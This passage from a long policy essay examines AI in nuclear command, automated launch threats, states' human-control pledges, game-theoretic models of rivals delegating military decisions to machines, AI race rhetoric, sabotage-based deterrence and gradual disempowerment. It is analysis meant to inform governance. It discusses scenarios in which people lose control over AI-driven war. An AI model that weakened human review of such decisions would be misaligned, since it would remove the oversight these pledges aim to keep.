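Three experiments in Britain tested this using a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, the decision stays with Putin. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and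 American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% either way) |
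| Support for acting despite the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. The researchers described the automated threat as one where a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They left that detail out of the other two experiments because a real system might have an override. An earlier version of the research, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also reports that explicit nuclear threats, automated or ordinary, were more credible and effective than an ambiguous one.

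The MPs' answers don't fit the theory well. Automation made them more willing to back down but no more likely to believe that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought that an unprecedented threat would make it easier to justify backing down to voters. Another possibility is that the MPs, who read both versions, noticed the difference and felt that it ought to matter. (The members of the public read only one version each.)

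The intelligence confirmation matters more than any of this because it removes the main obstacle to such a threat, which is that a rival can't see whether the machine is on or whether the leader can still switch it off. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this and leave the role of uncertainty to later research. Their results are decent evidence that a confirmed automated threat would be somewhat more effective, but they provide little evidence about whether a government could get one confirmed. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that states build such systems.

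In the scenario, Putin would give up influence over whether a nuclear war started in exchange for a modest change in British opinion. False alarms from the trigger would also make this exchange dangerous. If Russia's sensors made one judgement a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one false launch in a 30-day crisis would be about 3 percent.

### Influence without the power to launch

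AI can affect a nuclear decision even if it is not connected to the missiles. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks among command and control, the ability to retaliate after an attack, and non-nuclear weapons that use AI.

AI can enter nuclear command and control through the options a president sees, as well as through warning. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for limits on weapons, describes leaders with little time receiving a menu of countermoves that algorithms have devised. Kimball's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that such menus might leave out creative solutions. With eight minutes to decide, a president would have far less chance to ask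 for a missing option than in the case of the seized island.

But New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that software could estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of options tailored to the actual situation, which would let a president decide more carefully than is possible today. The advice might still be worse than what experienced people could give with days to think, but a missile attack doesn't allow that time. The argument is persuasive, but it leaves out the danger that small changes in a prompt may change the advice, as they did in the simulated crises. One partial protection would be to always list certain options, such as waiting for confirmation and calling the rival, however the software ranks them.

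Vaddi also warns that a president might approve only the overall plan for an attack, such as destroying China's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region might then find and attack the individual targets. No American nuclear delivery system works this way now. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who took part in the same interview, insists that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects AI to make many decisions after that, possibly including further nuclear use. Limiting or ending a nuclear war is also a strategic decision, so if McGuire is right, leaders might control how a war starts but have much less influence over how far it goes.

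AI may be most likely to cause a nuclear crisis through its use in conventional operations. If the United States were fighting China with conventional weapons, it might use software like Maven to find missile launchers, some of which might carry nuclear missiles. Each strike could look sensible to the staff approving it, while leaders in Beijing saw their ability to retaliate shrink and considered whether to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. This could happen without any AI system recommending nuclear war, and the American president might not know that Chinese leaders were considering a nuclear strike.

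Vaddi sees an advantage in the same technology. If a conventional drone can reliably destroy a mobile launcher hidden in a forest, the United States no longer needs to reserve two or three nuclear weapons for it, and could in time have a smaller arsenal. But FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that tracking other countries' nuclear forces could make those countries doubt their ability to retaliate and lead them to build more weapons. Kimball's editorial cites India's attack on nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan as an example of the danger. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack does not automatically lead to nuclear use, but one case gives little reassurance about future attacks.

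Kimball says the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. A cyberattack meant to disrupt an air campaign could then look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

It is hard to establish from outside how much AI has been integrated into nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who assessed AI in nuclear systems in 2024, said in an interview with War on the Rocks (2026) that this integration was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear communications, but the department was concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

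The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, gave a different impression in March 2026. He told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data, according to testimony quoted by Kimball. Both accounts may be right, because a headquarters can use AI heavily for analysis without putting any into the systems that carry launch orders. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats, according to Agahi. Automation is therefore advancing mainly in the assessments that come before a launch decision. The false-alarm arithmetic shows that changing an estimate at that stage can matter as much as changing a sensor.

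### What nuclear states have promised

The American promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons seems to have received little debate before it entered the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended that states affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, proposed a similar statement. He recalls in the ChinaTalk interview that Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would do otherwise, and he thinks they accepted the statement because they had more pressing matters to argue about.

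By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some such statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The exceptions were Israel and North Korea. The statements cover different things:

| State | Main commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use (2022, repeated in May 2026) |
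| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| Britain and France, with the United States | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (with the United States, November 2024) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) |
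| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports human control of decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

The American, British and French wording is much broader than the Chinese wording because it includes the word "informing". Warning and the preparation of options both inform the decision, so in principle people have to control those as well. The statement that presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 covers only the decision itself, so a president who chose freely after reading a false warning written by a machine would still comply with it.

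American law is narrower than the American pledge. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human action in executing the president's nuclear decisions. This principle protects the step at which crews carry out an order, but doesn't apply to the briefing that led the president to give it. AI Frontiers interprets the section more broadly, as a call for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions in general.

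Russia took longer to say anything specific. In comments to the UN in December 2024, it described human control as an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. In January 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia had still made no commitment comparable to the others. Russia came closer in its report to that year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised "strict oversight" by the country's highest leaders. The wording would probably permit Perimeter, since an officer makes the final launch decision in that system.

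Some nuclear-armed states' votes at the United Nations have not matched their pledges of human control. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Four of those six had already promised human control in some form or did so within months. They may have objected to the UN setting terms for their whole command system rather than just the launch decision. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia again opposed, but it led only to informal discussions in Geneva.

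India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states, all of which boycotted the conference, to ensure human control of their weapons.

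### Making the promise work

Three weeks after the Lima statement, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argued that ruling out a launch by machine does little to prevent an unintended one. The arithmetic of false alarms supports them. No government has shown much interest in letting software fire nuclear weapons on its own, so promising not to changes little. Even if people kept launch authority in every country, they could still start a nuclear war by believing a wrong assessment. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that merging many sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in the information that leaders rely on (quoted in Kimball).

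The promise still gives officials a reason to refuse a proposal for automatic launch. It also makes such a system harder for a leader to use as a threat, because announcing the system would openly break the promise.

The most concrete proposal is for "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that stop automated action from leading to nuclear use or escalation without human approval. Kimball would keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems, and ban AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or revising them during a war. The physical separation is a small burden compared with the danger it protects against, and it's hard to see a good reason to refuse it. It wouldn't have helped Petrov, however, because the danger that night was that people might believe a false alarm. The ban on AI in nuclear targeting is more debatable. It would prevent a machine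 from narrowing the president's options, but would also rule out better estimates of how many civilians each option would kill.

McGuire thinks it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, since he expects it to be hugely useful for detecting attacks. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also accepts some uses, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, but makes meaningful human control the first of its five principles. The FAS proposal is a common framework for assessing the risk of each use. A case-by-case approach fits the evidence better than a general ban, because the same software could reduce false alarms in one place and undermine the independence of two sensors in another.

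Governments could test whether people in the warning system have any influence by planting false alerts, as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. They would have to do this on equipment separate from the live system. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the American warning system and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off before officers established that the alert was false.

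Giving leaders more time would probably do more than any rule about software. Kimball wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. If a president did not have to launch silo missiles before the warheads landed, a false alarm would usually become obvious within half an hour, when nothing exploded. Defenders of prompt launch reply that an enemy might be tempted to destroy the silos if it expected the president to wait. The strength of that temptation would depend on whether missile submarines are safe from attack, and AI that made it possible to track them at sea would weaken the case for waiting.

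All these measures are difficult to check from outside. Kimball proposes that nuclear states report regularly to an international group of experts on their use of AI, and his editorial also proposes independent audits. States can count a rival's silos by satellite, but they can't see what software its warning centre runs, and no government will readily let a rival's inspectors examine its code. A state that refrains from automating may therefore have to trust that its rival is doing the same.

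## Whether great-power rivalry forces states to automate

A government that noticed its staff approving machine-made plans without reading them could order them to slow down, but it might not dare to if it expected a rival to continue at full speed. The fourth premise of the erosion argument is that rivalry stops states from restoring human influence in this way. A simple game shows the conditions under which this would happen.

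### One choice with three sets of payoffs

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to keep human review of military actions or delegate those actions to machines. If both keep review, each gets a payoff of 3. If both delegate, each gets 1, because their machines may start or widen wars that neither side wants. If only one delegates, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0, because the rival's forces must wait for human review and react too slowly to win battles.

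Delegating is then better whatever the rival does. A state that delegates gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival reviews, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival delegates. Both states therefore delegate and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say that rivalry leaves states no choice usually have something like it in mind.

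Now suppose the machines are unreliable. A state that delegates alone still wins battles, but its systems sometimes sink a neutral ship or mistake an exercise for an invasion, so its payoff falls to 2. Against a rival that reviews, review is now better, by 3 to 2. Against a rival that delegates, delegating is still better, by 1 to 0. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each could leave to chase a hare. The right choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival keeps review:

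payoff from review = 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

payoff from delegating = 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Review is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means when *p* is above one half.

Finally, suppose that a state that keeps review while its rival automates also gets 2, perhaps because the rival's machines waste their missiles on decoys. Each state then does better by keeping review whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 if its rival keeps review and 2 instead of 1 if its rival automates, so neither needs a treaty to keep it.

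| Game | Delegating alone pays | Reviewing alone pays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | Always delegate |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 0 | Review if the rival is more than 50% likely to |
| Safe review | 2 | 2 | Always review |

Whether two states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much delegation helps in battle and how often it goes wrong. Suppose delegating alone adds 2 to a state's payoff of 3 through speed, but carries a probability *q* of a disaster that subtracts 10. The expected payoff is then 3 + 2 − 10*q*. If *q* is 10 percent, the result is 4 and the states face a prisoner's dilemma. If *q* is 30 percent, the result is 2 and they are in a stag hunt. Leaders have to guess *q*, and systems that fail mainly in unfamiliar conditions may show few faults before a war. A government that believes the risk is 10 percent when it is really 30 will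 delegate because it thinks it has no choice.

The benefit of automation also depends on the task. A warship that waits for a person to approve each shot at incoming missiles may sink, so navies have had defences with automatic modes since the 1980s. Paul Scharre, who according to 80,000 Hours led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that navies have seldom used these modes in combat. A cabinet deciding whether to start a war gains almost nothing by deciding in seconds. Rivalry should therefore push states hard to delegate missile defence, but much less to delegate strategic decisions.

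Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, has asked how the United States would respond if competitors used "Terminators" that made decisions faster but made bad ones. In missile defence, it might have to match them. It would be foolish to copy a rival's machines if they made bad decisions about whether to go to war, however fast they were. The choice is harder when speed helps but a mistake could widen the war, as when a commander must decide whether to strike launchers across a border before they move.

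### How mistaken beliefs can start a race

A state that arms itself to feel safer often makes its rival feel less safe. The rival arms in response, and both may end up less secure. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side wants a war.

In a stag hunt, mutual delegation can begin with a small change in belief. A state that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to keep human review expects a payoff of 1.8 from review and 1.6 from delegating, so it keeps review. Suppose a faulty intelligence report lowers its estimate to 40 percent. It then expects 1.2 from review and 1.4 from delegating, so it delegates. The rival sees this, lowers its own estimate and delegates too. Each government can cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to delegate, although both would have kept review if the report had been accurate.

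Such mistakes are easy to make because human review, like the software in a warning centre, is almost invisible from outside. Scharre adds that states can count each other's tanks and aircraft, but can only be sure whose swarming algorithm is better by fighting. This uncertainty can also cause wars directly, since both sides may believe they would win.

Mistaken beliefs have driven military build-ups before. In the late 1950s, many American officials thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its force over the following decade.

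Automated analysis can itself produce mistaken beliefs. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as blood bank stocks and leaders' whereabouts. According to Scharre, KGB agents fed it bogus data because their superiors judged them on how much they collected. A modern version might have better data, but its designers still could not check its estimates against real surprise attacks.

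Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a term for relations between the United States and China. In his chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he argues that each country hopes AI will change the balance in its favour, so neither is only trying to preserve the status quo. He warns that they could "win the race but lose security". If he is right, correcting mistaken beliefs would help less than it would in a stag hunt, because a state that wants an advantage may delegate even when it is sure its rival will not.

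### What the two armed forces are doing

Scharre sees the United States and China as being in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. Scholars use "arms race" for unusually high military spending driven by competition between two countries, and he cites an older Bloomberg estimate that AI accounted for about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He argues that both countries will have roughly the same technology, and that it matters little whether American labs are six or twelve months ahead if the Pentagon takes five or ten years to use what they make.

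Former security officials put similar weight on adoption. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) quotes Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, as saying that a feast is no use to somebody whose "jaw is wired shut". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, worries that bureaucracy will slow the Pentagon and that China's armed forces will be better placed to integrate AI, according to an 80,000 Hours summary of an interview with him.

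The 1 percent figure is out of date. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026, the first to list autonomy separately, was close to it, with $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, or about 1.4 percent of the total, but the Pentagon's efforts have intensified since. Budgets are also a poor measure of the pressure to reduce human influence. Removing a reviewer costs nothing and may save a salary, so two states could compete to drop human checks without unusual spending.

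Some American conduct fits the premise that rivalry leads states to remove human checks. The Pentagon's January memorandum, which holds that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, in effect treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In Geneva, American and Russian delegates got a requirement that people verify AI-identified targets removed from the experts' report. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. But Army Cyber Command still has people check its AI agents' work, and Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and skills in the armed forces, though Congress has not passed either.

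China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), call the adoption of AI "intelligentization", and President Xi Jinping has repeatedly told them to speed it up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the PLA has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. In the position papers that Qi describes, China insists that military AI must stay under human control, and he finds the papers close in spirit to American principles. But they leave a lot of room for delegating decisions to machines. In 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these so narrowly, for instance as impossible to stop once activated, that the ban would cover hardly any weapons an army would want.

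The Communist Party's control of the PLA could either limit delegation or encourage it. Political commissars and Party committees share authority with commanders at every level, and the Party regards its command of the army as essential to its rule. A machine that could widen a war without the leadership's approval would threaten that command. But leaders who distrust their officers may prefer software. Xi's purges of many senior commanders support this possibility, as does *The Machine Staff*'s interpretation of Chinese procurement documents. The PLA might therefore automate much of the work of colonels and generals while the leadership keeps tight control of decisions about war. Officers would lose influence, and Xi might gain some if the software's reports were accurate.

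The public record shows both countries adopting AI quickly and citing each other as a reason. It contains no case in which either gave up human approval of a strategic decision because the other had done so.

### The race as rhetoric

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even when there is no race, because it makes rivals feel threatened and discourages them from cooperating. They distinguished this from the danger that competitors in a real race will neglect safety and the danger that the winner will dominate the rest.

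ÓhÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats because they had inside knowledge and a narrow interest in competition. They also point out that Washington has let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd for a government in an all-out race.

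China's published strategy gives this view some support. Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the volume by Xiao and colleagues, writes that Chinese strategic documents don't use the term "artificial general intelligence", and that China has concentrated on applying AI throughout its economy. This is mildly reassuring about a race to superintelligence, although a secretive government could leave such a goal out of its published documents. It isn't reassuring about military adoption, since a state can also apply AI in its army. ÓhÉigeartaigh's criticism is therefore much stronger against the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence than against the claim that the PLA is trying to automate.

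The rhetoric can also be self-fulfilling. President Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins". SI, or "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. A Chinese planner who takes him at his word has to consider what the United States would do after winning. In the stag hunt, that is enough to lower the planner's estimate of the probability of American restraint below one half.

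### Is it rational to race for stronger AI?

A state can compete to build the strongest AI without delegating military decisions to it, since it could have the best models and still require people to approve its attacks. But a government that fears losing the AI race will be reluctant to slow down any use of AI, and stronger models will be able to take over more of what staffs and commanders do.

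Advocates of racing usually mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work. They argue that AGI would speed up science and industry so much that whoever controlled it first could dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would also make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it for extra safety work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps says she thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states misjudge one another's abilities then, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow and opaque one.

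The main reply is that racing defeats its own purpose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual racing gives each side a payoff of 2. They lower this to 1 because racing leaves less time for safety research and political agreement, and so raises the risk of preventive war, misuse and AI that nobody can control. They also lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and a small lead might not bring dominance. Racing alone then has no higher payoff than mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

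This step alone achieves less than it seems to, because a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. With those numbers, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back (3 either way) and better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the ranking is enough for this objection. Restraint is worthwhile only if mutual restraint is better than racing alone, or if holding back alone is less bad than they assume.

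They argue that cooperation would bring benefits of its own, such as shared safety research, and that human extinction might be considerably worse than domination by a rival, which makes joining a race less attractive even when the other side has started. Their best argument is that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. The table can't show this because it treats the two choices as independent. Nobody has tested how much restraint would influence China.

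Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race, or provoke a war during it, even if the AI stayed under control. They also argue that racing encourages secrecy, which is a practical problem for anyone who, like Kreps, hopes to race openly. Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume as Kreps, says that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security.

James Fearon, also in that volume, doubts that leading in AI would bring as large an advantage as either side thinks. He argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because the rival could use decoys and isolated networks and the attacker could not test the strike realistically. If so, a state that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion, and keeping slow human steps in its decisions would be much less dangerous than talk of winning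 or losing an AI race implies. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected its rival's AI to disarm it might still attack first.

### Deterring a rival's AI project

States might threaten to sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), instead of racing or trusting each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it "mutual assured AI malfunction" by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks on data centres and, as a last resort, extend to missile strikes.

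Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the idea into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives his own probability for each:

| Claim | Main reason for | Main reason against | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a huge one | Even superintelligence would struggle to neutralise nuclear weapons | About 70% |
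| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty afterwards | Attacks on American soil could start a war, and there is no clear line to enforce | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | Americans want to avoid a nuclear war more than they want dominance | It might think China was bluffing, or move its data centres underground | About 60% |

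Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small disagreements about each one. If each were ten points higher, the product would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider such deterrence worth studying but probably temporary. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer large data centres, leaving fewer targets to attack. A state might also fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed the site housed a secret project. Deterrence also requires both sides to understand the threat, and some officials in a large government may not know about it.

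Even successful deterrence would do little to preserve human review in the armed forces. Sabotage could delay the next generation of models, but an army can delegate to the models it already has. Frequent cyberattacks on data centres would also increase the demand for automated defences, because people can't respond fast enough.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might lose control over war without a dramatic race or contest over superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which each organisation hands a little more work to AI because those that don't will fall behind. In this scenario, governments, economies and armies eventually no longer depend on people, so they stop responding to what people want.

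Governments have always needed soldiers to fight and workers to supply them, which gave ordinary people some influence over how long a war could last. In 1917 so many Russian soldiers deserted that their government could hardly go on fighting. An automated army wouldn't desert, so a president who had one might have more influence over the war than any earlier president, and everyone else might have less. Experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would make war politically easier to wage and make "riskless warfare" seem normal.

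Leaders could also lose influence because delegation changes the payoffs of later choices. Suppose a state could once have kept human review without its rival doing the same, for a payoff of 2. After ten years of delegating, its experienced reviewers have retired and its staff colleges have stopped training new ones. Going back by itself would now leave it slow and clumsy, with a payoff of 0. The state has moved from safe review to a stag hunt, and it would need confidence that its rival would also choose review before going back.

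There is little direct evidence that armed forces have reached this point. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude with other models, and replacing AI with trained people would presumably take longer. Yet armies have rebuilt lost skills before, sometimes quickly, when a war made them necessary. If an automated army performed badly, its government would have a strong reason to bring people back. It would be more worrying if an automated army won its battles while its government was losing influence over the war, because nobody in charge would see a reason to change anything.

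### Whether rivals can hold back

Rival states have agreed to limit their weapons even while preparing to fight each other. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and the START agreements cut the number of long-range ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat these as proof that rivals can agree on limits that benefit both. But the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last of the START agreements, expired in February 2026.

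Each side also had ways of checking the other. Inspectors under the INF treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI, and researchers can't yet read a model's internal workings well enough to convince a suspicious foreign government. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be the closer precedent. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

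Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into nearly everything a country does. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through special hardware or watermarks. That would make an agreement easier to check, but a watermark identifying a system as military would not show whether a person reads its recommendations.

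States could also help each other build safer systems. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research in the same spirit, since nobody gains when a rival loses control of its AI. This would probably prevent accidents, but it could also give states more reason to let machines act without human review. In the example above, cutting the risk of disaster from 30 percent to 10 percent raises the payoff of delegating alone from 2 to 4, which turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

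People inside AI companies have also pressed for a slowdown. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

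This is how companies in a stag hunt would behave, since each would accept a delay if the others had to accept it too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Both explanations may be partly right. A company also risks much less by asking for a common rule than by holding back alone. Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon by keeping its limits on military use, much like the state that gets 0 when it alone keeps review. Amodei's proposals concern how companies build AI, so they would not stop an army from delegating to models it had already bought.

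In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). The two governments held a first discussion during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, at the White House, the two presidents set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Most of the topics that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*) were dangers that both governments face from others, such as runaway AI agents and terrorists with biological weapons, and these are easier to discuss than either country's own forces.

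The presidents discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. In a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

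If both leaders meant it, the agreement is the best evidence so far against the idea that rivalry makes human review impossible. Two governments that thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma would have little reason to make such a promise, except for show. The agreement's wording is weak, however, because even Lund, the officer who approved strikes on both clinics, was "involved" in every decision. Neither government has said what counts as a major action, and neither can verify that the other is keeping its promise.

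The incident channel may be more useful in the short run, because it addresses the mistaken beliefs that can turn a stag hunt into a race. Qi suggests limiting it to a few questions that officials could answer within hours: when an incident began, what it affected, whether somebody might have faked it, and what they were doing to contain it. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship because of a software fault, Beijing could say so before Washington concluded that China had handed its navy over to machines, though Washington would still have to believe the explanation.

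## What scenarios, exercises and forecasts can show

Trump and Xi may keep to what they agreed in Shenzhen about human involvement, or one of them may drop it in the first serious crisis. People who make claims about the future rely on some mixture of five methods: continuing a measured trend, asking experts or crowds for probabilities, planning for several different futures, writing a single detailed story, and putting people in roles to watch what they decide. Some of these methods would be much more useful than others to a defence ministry that wants to know whether a president's own judgement will still determine, in 2032, whether a war widens.

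### Continuing a trend

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it into the future. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete by how long a human professional would need to do them. The length at which the best models succeed half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

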